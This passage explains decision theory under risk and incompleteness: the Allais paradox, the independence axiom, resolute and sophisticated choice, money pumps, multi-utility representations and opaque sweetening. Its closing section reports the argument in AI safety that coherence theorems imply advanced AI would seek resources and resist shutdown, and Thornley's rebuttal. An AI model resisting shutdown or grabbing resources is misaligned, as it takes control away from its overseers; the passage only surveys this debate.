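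It weakens further in their online experiment with 500 participants, where 75% adopted independence and 25% adopted its opposite. Participants revised their choices to fit independence in 31% of conflicts, and to fit the opposite rule just as often. A willingness to change one's choices to match a rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule is good. People with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking were about twice as likely to change their choices as to give up independence (36% against 17%), while those with above-average scores did each about equally often (27% against 30%).

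Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the design in response to its critics. They left out the opposite rules, whose presence may have made the standard axioms look better by contrast. They also let everyone reconsider all their choices, including people who had not adopted the axiom and those who had not violated it. Their four axioms included branch independence, but not independence in its general form. Branch independence says that if two lotteries give the same prize with the same probability, replacing that prize with another in both should not reverse the preference between them. The Allais choices test exactly this, since the common prize on tickets 12–100 changes from a million to nothing.

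About a quarter of the behaviour in this experiment consisted of violations that the experimenters could classify with confidence. Nearly 70% of these were intentional, meaning that the subjects kept their choices and rejected the axiom. Intentional violations outnumbered mistakes for every axiom except stochastic dominance. Herweg and colleagues chose lotteries that gave people a reason to violate the axioms, such as avoiding regret, so the 70% is not an estimate for choices in general. It does show that many people stand by a violation that has an intelligible reason behind it, after seeing their choices alongside the axiom.

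## The Allais agent in a two-stage choice

Suppose Vera follows Buchak's rule with the risk function r(p) = p², and that nothing, 1 million and 5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for her. She then makes both Allais choices.

The choice between the sure million and the 99% gamble can also come in two stages. A host first draws one of the 100 tickets. If it is one of tickets 12–100, Vera gets a million and has no choice to make. If it is one of tickets 1–11, the host tells her so and lets her choose between a million and a gamble that pays 5 million on tickets 2–11 and nothing on ticket 1. She has an 11% chance of reaching this choice, and the gamble then has a 10/11 chance of winning.

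Before the draw, a plan to take the million guarantees her a million, which is worth 1. A plan to gamble gives her the 99% gamble, worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901. So she plans to take the million. But if she reaches the choice, the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, and the million is still worth 1, so she now prefers to gamble.

She changes her mind because her rule gives the same step a different weight at the later choice. Her tastes are the same, and her plan already allowed for the news about the ticket. Seen from the start, gambling lowers her chance of at least a million from 100% to 99%, which subtracts 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, and gives her a 10% chance of going on to 5 million, which adds 0.1² = 0.01. Seen from the later choice, it lowers her chance of at least a million to 10/11, which subtracts 0.17, and gives her a 10/11 chance of going on to 5 million, which adds 0.83.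 Under expected utility, the gain is ten times the loss at both points, so reaching the choice cannot change her preference.

Other people who make the Allais choices might still prefer the million at the later point. The Allais choices alone do not settle this, as Gustafsson (2020) notes in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*. But if tickets 12–100 pay nothing, those people make the opposite reversal. They plan to gamble, since they prefer the 10% gamble to the 11% gamble, and then take the million once they learn that the ticket is between 1 and 11. Only someone indifferent at the later point avoids both reversals.

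### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

A naive agent makes the plan that looks best without asking whether she will carry it out. Naive Vera plans to take the million but changes her mind if she gets the chance, so she ends up with the 99% gamble she had rejected.

A sophisticated agent predicts her later choices and works backwards from them. Vera knows that she would gamble, so she does not count the guaranteed million as available. If she has no other options, she too ends up with the 99% gamble, but unlike the naive agent, she would pay to commit herself in advance. If her utility rises evenly up to the first million, each $1,000 adds 0.001 to it, and she would give up as much as $9,900 to receive the million without facing the later choice.

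A resolute agent makes the plan that looks best and keeps to it, even when she would choose differently without it. If Vera is resolute, she takes the million at the later point and pays nothing for her guarantee. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed and defended this approach in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990).

### Hammond's theorem

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond derived independence from conditions on behaviour in decision trees like Vera's. Suppose an agent prefers lottery A to lottery B and faces a tree that leads with probability p to a choice between them, and otherwise to lottery C.

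- If the agent looks only forward, C is irrelevant once the choice arrives, so the agent takes A.
- If the agent acts as planned (dynamic consistency), the plan must have been to take A.
- If the shape of the tree makes no difference, planning to take A amounts to choosing pA + (1−p)C over pB + (1−p)C in a single step.

The agent therefore prefers the mixture with A, as independence requires. Many statements of the result mention only dynamic consistency and looking forward, and leave the condition about the tree's shape implicit. The conditions must hold in every finite tree, because the proof involves constructing whatever tree is needed. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, posted an AI model's plain-language summary of the premises, which Hammond called very good.

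Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, restates the theorem in terms of regret. Regret here concerns results that the agent could have recognised in advance as a mistake, not bad luck after a good decision. Only complete and transitive preferences that satisfy independence can explain behaviour in every decision tree as the avoidance of such results.

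Each version of Vera gives up a different condition. Naive Vera does not act as she planned, and hardly anyone defends her. Sophisticated Vera gives up the condition that the tree's shape makes no difference. She gets the sure million when she chooses in one step and the 99% gamble when she chooses in two, although both trees formally offer the same two lotteries. In her defence, a plan she will not carry out is not a real option. But she can see that another way of choosing would have given her something she prefers.

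Rank-dependent rules like Buchak's are generally hard to combine with working backwards. In *Dynamic Choice and Nonexpected Utility* (1998), Rakesh Sarin and Peter Wakker found that such rules fit their conditions for sequential choice only if the agent departs from expected utility in at most one stage of the tree.

Resolute Vera no longer looks only forward, because when she learns that the ticket is between 1 and 11, her choice depends on what tickets 12–100 would have paid. The researcher Scott Garrabrant has argued against the forward-looking condition in general. Every argument for utility that he knows of assumes that once people observe something, they stop caring about the possibilities in which they observed something else, and he thinks they don't have to stop.

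In Hammond's framework, anything that should affect a decision, including regret or the way the decision came about, belongs in the description of the consequences. Redescribing outcomes this way can reconcile the Allais choices with independence, but it creates a problem for Hammond's proof, which needs to be able to place any outcome in any tree. An outcome such as "nothing, after giving up a sure million" can occur only in a tree that offers a sure million.

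### Paying not to know

Suppose Vera faces the one-stage choice between the sure million and the 99% gamble, and the host offers to tell her first, for free, whether the ticket is between 1 and 11. If she accepts, she will gamble whenever the ticket is in that range, so overall she faces the 99% gamble. If she declines, she will take the sure million. She prefers the sure million, so she declines the offer and would pay up to $9,900 to stay uninformed.

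Wakker argued in 1988 that any violation of independence can produce this aversion to free information. A theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967 rules out this aversion for anyone who maximises expected utility. Free information never makes such a person's decisions worse on average, because the person can always ignore it and choose as before. Vera can't count on ignoring it, because she knows she would act on it.

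Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on “Nonexpected utility as aversion of information”*, accepts the argument only when one draw settles both options, as with the tickets here. If each option has its own draw, the news may show which option had the better draw, and someone who violates independence may be glad to hear it.

The economist David Kelsey objected in the same exchange that people can have good reasons to avoid information. Someone might refuse a cancer test because a positive result would make medical insurance unobtainable. Kelsey acknowledged that the news takes options away in this case. Vera, however, keeps all of hers. He was more worried by the case of someone who refuses a test for a fatal gene to avoid living with the answer. Wakker replied that the person should be indifferent to the answer if it affected neither later actions nor utility. Dread is part of how someone's life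 goes, so it belongs in the outcomes, whereas Vera's refusal does not depend on any feeling.

Buchak accepts that cautious agents may turn down free evidence, and defends them by arguing that evidence can mislead. If Vera takes the evidence, she has a 1% chance of drawing ticket 1 and losing a million she would otherwise have had. Her rule gives that possibility more weight than its probability. This explains why she refuses, but it will persuade only someone who already accepts the extra weight.

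An expected utility maximiser can replace a later part of a decision tree with its value and then forget the details. The decision theorist Irving LaValle, another of the commentators on Wakker, pointed out that people who violate independence cannot do this. Their present choice may depend on every risk they will ever face, so they would have to consider all of them. Rachael Briggs later raised a similar objection to Buchak's theory. Buchak granted that the theory has practical drawbacks of this kind but denied that they make cautious agents irrational.

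### The money pump

Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes how a trader could use the two-stage choice to extract money from people like Vera. Vera starts with a guaranteed million. Before the draw, the trader offers to leave if she pays $1,000. If she refuses and the ticket is between 1 and 11, the trader will offer to exchange her million for the 10/11 chance of 5 million.

Sophisticated Vera knows that she would accept the exchange. She therefore pays now, because paying leaves her with $999,000 for certain, worth 0.999, while refusing would leave her with the 99% gamble, worth 0.9901. But she could have kept the whole million by turning down both offers.

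She has been money-pumped under the usual definition, which requires only that someone knowingly pay for what they could have kept for free. This holds even though she might say that the $1,000 bought protection from her own later choice. The philosopher Elliott Thornley made this point against *On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong that had called sophisticated agents immune to money pumps, and its author added a correction.

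Gustafsson has another argument, adapted from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, that makes no assumption about the choice between the million and the 10/11 gamble. A fair coin decides which Allais choice Vera faces. On heads, she can pay $1,000 for the sure million or have the 99% gamble for free. On tails, she can pay $1,000 for the 10% gamble or have the 11% gamble for free. Her preferences are strong enough that she pays either way.

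| Plan before the toss | Chance of 5 million | Chance of 1 million | Chance of nothing | Fee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay on heads and on tails | 5% | 50% | 45% | $1,000 |
| Never pay | 5% | 50% | 45% | None |

The two plans give her the same chances of every prize, but one costs $1,000. Foresight does not help her, because no further choice follows this one. A defender of Buchak cannot reject the comparison between the plans either, because Buchak accepts stochastic dominance, and anyone who accepts it must prefer never paying.

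These arguments assume that the rational choice at any point depends only on what can still follow from it, a condition that resolute agents reject. They also assume that preferences are irrational if they would force a mistake in some possible situation, even one that never arises. In the coin-toss case, Vera judges one plan better and then carries out the other, so her preferences conflict even if she never meets a trader who exploits them.

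The money pumps most directly show that mixing should never reverse a strict preference. The full independence axiom also rules out mixing that eliminates a strict preference. To derive the full axiom, Gustafsson has to add stochastic dominance, transitivity and completeness, and completeness needs a separate defence.

### Whether to keep to the plan

A resolute agent avoids all these traps. If Vera is resolute, she plans to refuse the trader's offers, or never to pay after the coin toss, and then follows her plan. McClennen takes this as an argument for resolute choice, because resolute agents do better by their own standards than sophisticated agents do.

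Gustafsson asks what Vera is doing when she takes the million at the later point. If she still prefers the gamble, she is knowingly choosing against her own preference, even after considering all her reasons. If making the plan changed her preference, she avoids the problem by acquiring new preferences, which doesn't defend the old ones. If making the plan left her unable to gamble, she faced a different decision tree, in which she could bind herself at the start.

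She might instead care about keeping to her plans, and so count "a million, as planned" as a better outcome than a million. Gustafsson finds this concern irrational in itself. She made the plan to have a guarantee from the start, but by the time she chooses, the draw has excluded tickets 12–100. Nothing she does now can affect what those tickets would have paid.

Thornley also raised this dilemma against *On The Independence Axiom*, which replies that it misdescribes people who try to make their wealth grow as fast as possible over a series of bets. Such people rank whole plans, and the ranking never changes. They only appear to act against their preferences if we assume their real preferences are the ones they would have in an isolated choice. Resolute Vera could say the same about her own ranking of plans.

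This is consistent, but it has an odd result. Suppose two people have Vera's risk function and utilities, the same savings, and the same choice between a million and a 10/11 chance of 5 million. One would have received a million on tickets 12–100, and the other would have received nothing. If both are resolute, the first takes the million and the second gambles, although their options are now identical. Someone who hates to throw away a guarantee has a reason to treat the cases differently, but expected utility theory can account for that reason by describing the outcomes more finely. Buchak's Bob cares only about what he ends up with, so he has no such reason, and his choices are harder to defend here than in the original Allais problem.

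### Many gambles taken together

Rejecting independence may matter less over a lifetime of smaller decisions than in the single large one considered so far. Suppose that someone offers Vera a coin toss that wins $200 or loses $100, and that her utility rises evenly with money for sums of this size. The average payoff is $50, but she values the toss at −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −$25 and refuses. Her rule gives a different answer if she evaluates several independent tosses as one gamble.

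| Number of tosses | Value of the whole batch | Value per toss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −$25 | −$25 |
| 2 | −$12.50 | −$6.25 |
| 3 | $9.38 | $3.13 |
| 10 | $236 | $23.57 |
| 100 | $4,155 | $41.55 |

She would accept three tosses together, and as the batch grows, the value per toss approaches the average of $50. *Expected utility without the independence axiom* (Armstrong, 2009) proves a general result of this kind. It assumes a utility function and replaces independence with two weaker conditions. A lottery whose results lie close enough to their average must be nearly as good as receiving that average for certain, and no lottery may be better than receiving its average for certain.

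Suppose an agent is offered n independent lotteries, each with an average value β above zero and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) below some limit K. Together the lotteries have an average of nβ and a spread of at most K√n. As n grows, the spread shrinks relative to the average, so accepting all of them becomes nearly as good as receiving nβ for certain. Refusing more than a small share would lower the average, and by the second condition no remaining gamble could make up for that. If n is large enough, the agent must therefore accept almost all the lotteries, much as an expected utility maximiser would.

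The conclusion can fail when the conditions aren't met. An agent who considers only the worst possible result violates the requirement about narrow lotteries, and values the hundred tosses at −$10,000. Independence between the lotteries also matters. If a single toss decided all hundred lotteries, Vera would value the batch at −$2,500.

The result also depends on how she chooses over time. Suppose she sees each result before deciding on the next toss. At the last toss, her earlier winnings are settled, so she compares gaining nothing with a gamble worth −$25 to her, and refuses. Sophisticated Vera foresees this, so she treats the second-to-last toss as the last and refuses it too. By the same reasoning, she refuses all hundred. If the results stayed hidden until the end, she would accept every toss, so she would pay a large sum not to see the results. Resolute Vera has no reason to avoid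 the results, because she can decide in advance when to stop and keep to that plan. With three tosses, a plan to stop after two straight wins is worth $10.94 to her, slightly more than accepting all three.

Johanna Thoma used a similar dependence to pose a dilemma for Buchak's theory in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (2019). If rational agents evaluate extended courses of action, the theory gives nearly the same advice as expected utility. If they may evaluate gambles separately, or group them as they like, the theory no longer describes a steady attitude to risk. Hayden Wilkinson replied in *Can Risk Aversion Survive the Long Run?* (2023) that long-run arguments do not defeat theories that allow for risk aversion.

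The arithmetic partly supports both of them. For small, frequent and unrelated risks, such as whether to insure a phone, Vera has little reason to depart from the average if she can consider them together over the long run. A choice of career or a million-dollar prize comes up at most a few times in a life, and no later risk is large enough to average it out.

### Growth rates and the logarithm

Armstrong's proof adds up gains and losses, whereas investment returns compound. *On The Independence Axiom* argues that this difference changes the conclusion and gives resolute choice a firmer basis. The essay draws on ergodicity economics, a programme associated with the physicist Ole Peters, which evaluates a gamble by how fast one person's wealth would grow if they kept taking it.

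Suppose a fair coin repeatedly raises a person's wealth by 50% or cuts it by 40%. The average gain is 5% per round. But one win and one loss multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so someone who stakes everything each time will almost certainly go broke in the long run. The high average comes from a few extremely lucky people. Maximising long-run growth in such a process means maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. When gains and losses are added to wealth instead of multiplying it, the essay's rule is to maximise expected wealth.

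The essay concludes that the agent's effective utility function depends on the process the agent is in, which violates independence. It also claims that nobody can exploit such an agent, because it chooses a strategy for the whole path and keeps to it, as a resolute agent does.

A commenter on the essay objected that the agent is just maximising expected log wealth. That is expected utility with a logarithmic utility function, so it satisfies independence. The process affects how much the agent bets but not how it ranks final results. The author replied that the two rules differ when gains are additive, because a logarithmic agent is still cautious in that case and a growth-rate agent is not.

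The two agents differ less than this suggests. For someone with $10,000, a coin toss that wins $110 or loses $100 raises the expected logarithm of wealth, so both agents accept it. Only the logarithmic agent refuses a toss that wins $5,500 or loses $5,000. Someone who keeps betting half their wealth risks ruin, which would end growth, so the logarithm seems to suit the agent's stated aim better here.

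The author also offered a case that directly violates independence. If the part that two lotteries share is a process that multiplies wealth, the rule may favour A over B in the remaining part, but if the shared part adds to wealth, it may favour B over A. However, the case for growth rates concerns the one path that a person actually follows. Once the shared part has failed to occur, it has no effect on how that person's wealth will grow, so the argument gives no reason to keep taking it into account, as resolute choice requires.

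Another commenter noted that people who maximise expected utility also keep to their plans. To support resolute choice, the essay would need a case where the growth-rate agent is tempted to depart from its plan and has good reason not to. A logarithmic agent is never tempted in this way, because its later preferences always agree with its plan.

For the same reason, the growth-rate argument does not help Vera. No one who maximises expected log wealth makes both Allais choices, whatever their wealth. The essay defends those choices separately, by saying that people can take more risk when the rest of the gamble provides a safety net. As a reader pointed out, people who make the Allais choices do the opposite. They play safe when tickets 12–100 pay a million, and gamble when those tickets pay nothing.

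## Two careers that cannot be ranked

The arguments about Vera assume completeness, meaning that she can compare any two options. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves called it "very dubious" that this assumption was an appropriate idealisation, as McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas recall in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021).

Suppose Ines can become a lawyer or a musician. Law would give her security and a good income, and music would give her work she loves. After long thought, she prefers neither. The salary for the law job then rises by $1,000. She prefers the better-paid law job to the original one, but she still doesn't prefer it to music.

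If Ines were indifferent between law and music, the raise would have settled the choice, because by transitivity anything better than law would also be better than music. An extra dollar settles a choice between two equal piles of cash in the same way. So law and music are not equally good for her, and neither is better, which violates completeness. Philosophers call this a preferential gap, and they call the test with the raise the small-improvement argument. *Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears 2024) describes the same pattern in a choice between the lives of an artist and a banker. Ines will eventually have to pick a career, but picking music would not show that she prefers it.

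The test relies on transitivity, so someone could keep completeness by giving up transitivity. Ines would then be indifferent between music and either law job, but prefer one law job to the other. *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* (2023) concludes that the case counts against completeness only for people with an independent reason to keep transitivity. Intransitive indifference is most plausible when people can't notice the differences, as with single grains of sugar in coffee. Ines notices the $1,000 and wants it, so she seems better described as having a gap in her preferences.

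A gap also need not prevent a rational choice, as van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens argue in *Small amendment arguments* (2025). If all three jobs are open to her, Ines can rule out the worse-paid law job and take either of the others.

### Several utility functions at once

No single utility function can represent Ines's preferences, because any function must give law a higher number than music, a lower one or the same one. In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann kept transitivity and independence, and added a weak continuity condition: if every mixture of A and B that includes some chance of A is better than C, then C is not better than B. He showed that, with finitely many outcomes, there is still a utility function whose expected value is higher for A than for B whenever the agent prefers A, and equal whenever the agent is indifferent.

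Aumann's result runs in only one direction. The function also puts law and music in some order, and the numbers don't reveal which differences stand for preferences and which merely fill gaps. A set of utility functions can keep that information. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that, under suitable conditions, incomplete preferences have a multi-utility representation. This is a set U of utility functions such that

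A ≽ B if and only if E_A[u] ≥ E_B[u] for every u in U,

where E_A[u] is the expected value of u under lottery A. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, offers two ways to think of the set. It can stand for several people who must agree unanimously, or for one person who is unsure of their future tastes.

Two functions are enough for Ines. The first gives more weight to security and income, the second to creative work.

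| Option | First function | Second function |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | 10 | 4 |
| Music | 4 | 10 |
| Teaching | 6 | 6 |
| Coin toss between law and music | 7 | 7 |

If the raise adds 0.1 to both scores for law, they become 10.1 and 4.1. The law job with the raise scores higher than the original law job on both functions, but still lower than music on the second.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom is too strong for this theory. Suppose a dream job scores (10, 10) and unemployment scores (0, 0). Ines prefers the dream job to law and law to unemployment, so the axiom implies that some mixture of the dream job and unemployment is exactly as good as law. But every such mixture has two equal scores, so none is exactly as good as law, which scores (10, 4). Combined with certain other conditions, continuity can also force preferences to be complete.

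Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok instead require that weak preferences survive in the limit. Suppose one sequence of lotteries approaches A and another approaches B. If each lottery in the first is at least as good as its counterpart in the second, then A must be at least as good as B. Given this condition, transitivity and independence, the representation exists for lotteries over any compact set of outcomes, such as all sums from $0 to $1 million. The set of functions is essentially unique, though rescaling a member or adding the average of two members changes no preference.

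McCarthy and colleagues asked how far the result extends beyond such cases. They used a version of continuity a little stronger than Aumann's: if every mixture of A and B that includes some chance of A is better than C, then B is at least as good as C. Any preferences with a multi-utility representation satisfy this condition. Together with independence and transitivity, it guarantees such a representation when there are countably many outcomes (finitely many, or as many as the whole numbers), but not when there are more.

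They also found that an extra condition, which they call countable domination, restores the guarantee. Roughly, it requires a countable list of differences in value such that every other difference is at most a finite multiple of one on the list. For lotteries with finitely many prizes, Leonetti found that the stronger requirement about limits guarantees a representation exactly when the set of possible outcomes is countable, which settled a question Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok had left open. None of these complications affects Ines, who has only a handful of careers to consider.

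### A coin toss that beats a career

The coin toss in the table scores higher than teaching on both functions, so Ines prefers it to teaching. But she prefers neither law nor music to teaching, so if she gives up a teaching post for the coin toss, she is certain to end up with a career she doesn't prefer to teaching.

Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, finds this hard to accept. The example is a consumer who likes both apples and oranges but can't always say how many of one make up for the other. Here (4, −2) means gaining four apples and losing two oranges. The consumer doesn't prefer (4, −2) or (−2, 4) to no change. An even chance of the two gives an average gain of one apple and one orange, which the consumer would like. But the consumer would get one of the two trades, not the average.

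Lederman turns this thought into a principle called Negative Dominance: one lottery is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. Hardly anyone would dispute this when preferences are complete, because it then amounts to the rule that one lottery is no better than another if its best outcome is no better than the other's worst.

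Lederman shows that the conflict arises even for a consumer who averages only within one kind of fruit, so that an even chance of gaining two apples or losing two is as good as no change. The conflict therefore does not require averaging apples and oranges together. The argument has three steps.

1. An even chance of (2, 0) or (−2, 0) is as good as no change, and so is an even chance of (0, 2) or (0, −2). By independence, a gamble with a quarter chance of each of the four is also as good as no change.
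2. Replace (−2, 0) with (−2, 2), and (0, −2) with (2, −2). Each replacement adds two pieces of fruit and takes nothing away. By independence, the gamble is now better than no change.
3. The outcomes (2, 0) and (2, −2) differ only in oranges, so an even chance of the two is as good as (2, −1). In the same way, (0, 2) and (−2, 2) average to (−1, 2). By independence, the whole gamble is as good as an even chance of (2, −1) or (−1, 2).

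So the consumer must prefer an even chance of (2, −1) or (−1, 2) to no change. If they prefer neither trade by itself, they violate Negative Dominance. Other numbers also work, as long as the consumer has gaps on both sides.

A multi-utility theory can avoid the conflict if its set contains every function that never decreases with more fruit. Negative Dominance then holds, but the functions give the same ranking so rarely that the agent can't even rank a sure four apples against an even chance of ten or none.

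Lederman prefers to weaken independence. In Lederman's theory, a lottery is as good as its average if the agent can compare all its outcomes with one another. An even chance of (4, 4) or (−2, −2) is as good as (1, 1), and therefore better than no change. An even chance of (4, −2) or (−2, 4) has the same average but is not better than no change, because the agent can't compare its outcomes. Independence still holds among lotteries whose outcomes are all comparable. Lederman proved that these rules are consistent with Negative Dominance and with stochastic dominance.

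Stochastic dominance needs a more careful definition here, because of a problem that Jeffrey Russell pointed out. Suppose one lottery gives a 70% chance of (2, 2) and a 30% chance of no change, and another gives equal chances of (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2). The first gives a 70% chance of something at least as good as (2, 0), and the second gives about 67%. The same is true for (0, 2), and the first also gives a better chance of (2, 2). The first lottery therefore dominates by the usual definition, even though it has a 30% chance of an outcome worse than anything in the second. Lederman instead uses a definition that divides both lotteries into matching slices of probability and requires each slice of the better lottery to be at least as good as its partner.

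Lederman's theory has its own drawbacks. It has no known utility formula, and it violates independence in a way that the reasoning behind the Allais choices does not justify. In the first step above, each half of the four-way gamble is as good as no change, but in Lederman's theory the whole gamble is not as good as no change. People who make the Allais choices can say that mixing destroyed a guarantee, but here there was no guarantee to destroy. Lederman acknowledges that these violations need a new justification.

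Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, reject Negative Dominance instead. Their example is a job offer with a choice of two contracts. The plain contract pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday. The mystery contract is a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values money and holidays linearly has reason to prefer the plain contract, since it offers more of both than the mystery contract does on average. Yet they might be unable to rank the plain contract against either possible outcome of the mystery contract. Francis and Gustafsson think that accepting Negative Dominance means caring about overall rankings for their own sake, when people should attend to the considerations behind them.

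The strength of Lederman's complaint depends on why Ines's preferences have gaps. If one of her two functions is right but nothing settles which, then one result of the coin toss is better than teaching either way, since law is better on the first function and music is better on the second. The toss is then worth taking, and Negative Dominance fails only because it requires a particular career that beats teaching on both functions. If neither function is right by itself, and Ines has no view on how to trade income against creative work, Lederman's complaint has more force, because the coin toss cannot give her a view that she lacks.

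Tarsney and colleagues use Negative Dominance to argue against gaps altogether. Suppose Ines has a brother, Jonas, for whom law and music are also incomparable. A coin toss decides both careers under one of two schemes.

| | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First scheme, Ines | Law | Music |
| First scheme, Jonas | Music | Law |
| Second scheme, Ines | Law with a raise | Music |
| Second scheme, Jonas | Law with a raise | Music |

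Each sibling has an even chance of law or music under both schemes, but only the second includes the raise. The second scheme therefore gives each of them a better prospect, so it seems better overall. Yet if the two careers are incomparable, every possible result of the second scheme is incomparable with every result of the first. Negative Dominance then implies that the second scheme is not better. One way to avoid this conflict is to deny that the careers are incomparable.

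Tarsney and colleagues see why someone might resist, since it would be strange if principles about gambles settled whether a lawyer's life is better than a musician's. They also note that the same two principles conflict even without gaps, in cases with infinitely many possible outcomes and populations of unlimited size, so at least one of the principles must have exceptions. They think the most natural response for people who want to keep gaps is to give up Negative Dominance.

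### Opaque sweetening

In 2010, the philosopher Caspar Hare published a related puzzle known as opaque sweetening. In a version for Ines, a coin toss determines what two sealed envelopes contain.

| | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain envelope | Law | Music |
| Sweetened envelope | Music and $1 | Law and $1 |

Judged by her overall prospects, Ines should take the sweetened envelope. It gives her the same chances of the two careers as the plain one, plus a dollar either way, so it stochastically dominates. But she has no reason to prefer it when she compares the envelopes in each state of the world separately. If the coin lands heads, the choice is between law and music plus a dollar, and she can't rank those. If it lands tails, the choice is between music and law plus a dollar, and she can't rank those either.

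Negative Dominance does not settle the question, because it permits a preference for the sweetened envelope as long as law with a dollar is better than law, which it is. The reasoning by states needs a stronger principle, one that compares outcomes only under the same result of the coin toss. Miriam Schoenfield, Ryan Doody, and Adam Bales with two co-authors have defended principles of this kind, while Hare rejects them.

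One argument for reasoning by states appeals to what Ines would think if she knew more. She is certain that she won't prefer the contents of the sweetened envelope once she sees the coin, so she might defer to that judgment now. But Francis and Gustafsson show that a rule of deferring in this way can't hold in general. Suppose one ticket gives her law plus a dollar on heads and law alone on tails, and another gives her the dollar on tails instead. She clearly should be indifferent between the tickets before the toss, even though she knows she won't be indifferent after it.

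A second argument assumes that the point of choosing well is to get outcomes one prefers. The sweetened envelope is certain not to give Ines an outcome she prefers to the alternative. Francis and Gustafsson reply that one natural way to apply this idea leads to cyclic preferences. Suppose she counts a state as neutral whenever she can't rank the two results, and prefers a gamble if it does better in some state and worse in none. Now suppose there are three equally likely states.

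| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gamble 1 | Law and $1 | Music | Law |
| Gamble 2 | Law | Law and $1 | Music |
| Gamble 3 | Music | Law | Law and $1 |

Gamble 1 beats gamble 2 in the first state, gamble 2 beats gamble 3 in the second, and gamble 3 beats gamble 1 in the third. In each comparison, the other two states are neutral. Under a rule that requires a preference whenever the other states are neutral, Ines would therefore prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, gamble 2 to gamble 3, and gamble 3 to gamble 1, and would be open to the same trades as Maurice. This counts against the rule. Someone who says only that Ines may have no preference between the envelopes can avoid this problem.

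Francis and Gustafsson therefore add a direct argument. Suppose three equally likely draws give Ines law, music and unemployment, in that order. She can easily compare law and unemployment, so it should not matter to her which of their two draws brings which. We can exchange them, which gives unemployment, music, law. Exchanging music and unemployment then gives music, unemployment, law, and exchanging unemployment and law gives music, law, unemployment.

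Ines should be indifferent at every step, so by transitivity she is indifferent between the first arrangement and the last, which differ only in that law and music have changed places. The third draw gives unemployment in both, so it can be ignored, and she must also be indifferent about which side of a coin brings law. She can therefore swap the two careers in the plain envelope without making it better or worse for her. After the swap, the sweetened envelope is better whichever way the coin lands.

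The argument uses independence twice, once to extend each exchange to all three draws and once to drop the third draw at the end. Someone who already rejects independence can reject both steps. Still, refusing the sweetened envelope seems harder to defend, because it makes Ines's choice depend on which side of a fair coin is assigned to which career, even though she has no interest in the coin itself.

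### Money pumps and a policy that blocks them

Because his preferences were cyclical, Maurice paid for trades that left him where he started. A trader can try something similar with Ines, who starts with an offer from the law firm. The trader offers to exchange it for a place in an orchestra, and then to exchange the orchestra place for the same law job with $1,000 less pay. She prefers neither side of either trade, so she may accept both and end up with a worse version of the job she started with.

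Unlike Maurice, Ines can turn down either trade without acting against a preference. Elliott Thornley, the philosopher who defended money pumps against *On The Independence Axiom*, has proposed a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option you have already turned down, which protects agents like her. Under this policy, if Ines gives up law for music, she then refuses law at a lower salary.

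With foresight and transitive preferences, Ines can always follow this policy without choosing against a preference. Suppose she turned down A and later has to choose between B, which is worse than A, and C. The policy rules out B, so it conflicts with her preferences only if C is worse than B. But then both would be worse than A, and with foresight she would not have turned A down to reach them. Ines therefore only has to settle choices that her preferences leave open, whereas resolute Vera had to take the million even though the gamble was better by her rule.

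*Money-Pump Arguments* tries to block this escape with a pump that relies on caution. Ines holds the law offer, and the trader will make her at most four proposals, stopping as soon as she accepts one.

1. She keeps the law job but pays $1.
2. She keeps the law job but pays $2.
3. She exchanges the law job for music.
4. She exchanges the law job for music and pays $1.

She reasons backwards. At the fourth proposal she might accept or refuse, because she can't rank law against music minus a dollar. So refusing the third risks ending with music minus a dollar, which is worse than music, and can't lead to anything she prefers to music. Being cautious, she would accept the third. At the second, she is therefore in effect choosing between law minus $2 and music, and might take either. So refusing the first risks ending with law minus $2, and can't lead to anything she prefers to law minus $1.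 She accepts the first and pays the dollar, though she could have refused all four proposals and kept the job for free.

The weak point is Ines's caution, since she is guarding against choices that are entirely up to her. If she turns down the first proposal and remembers doing so, Thornley's policy rules out the second, and the danger disappears. Gustafsson assumes, as in the pumps against Vera, that past options have no bearing on a rational choice. That assumption is more plausible when it protects a clear preference than when, as here, it stops someone from using the past to settle an open question.

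### Whether advanced AI must have complete preferences

The dispute matters to AI safety because many researchers in the field have relied on "coherence theorems". They take these theorems to prove that any agent that doesn't act as if maximising expected utility will sometimes choose a strategy that is worse by its own standards. They conclude that advanced AI systems would come to maximise expected utility, because such systems would avoid these strategies. They often add that the systems would seek resources and resist being shut down.

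Thornley denies that any such theorem exists. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem connects axioms with a formula and is not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which construct bets that are certain to lose, restrict an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money pumps can connect violating the axioms with dominated strategies, but only with extra assumptions, including that the agent doesn't follow a policy like the one above.

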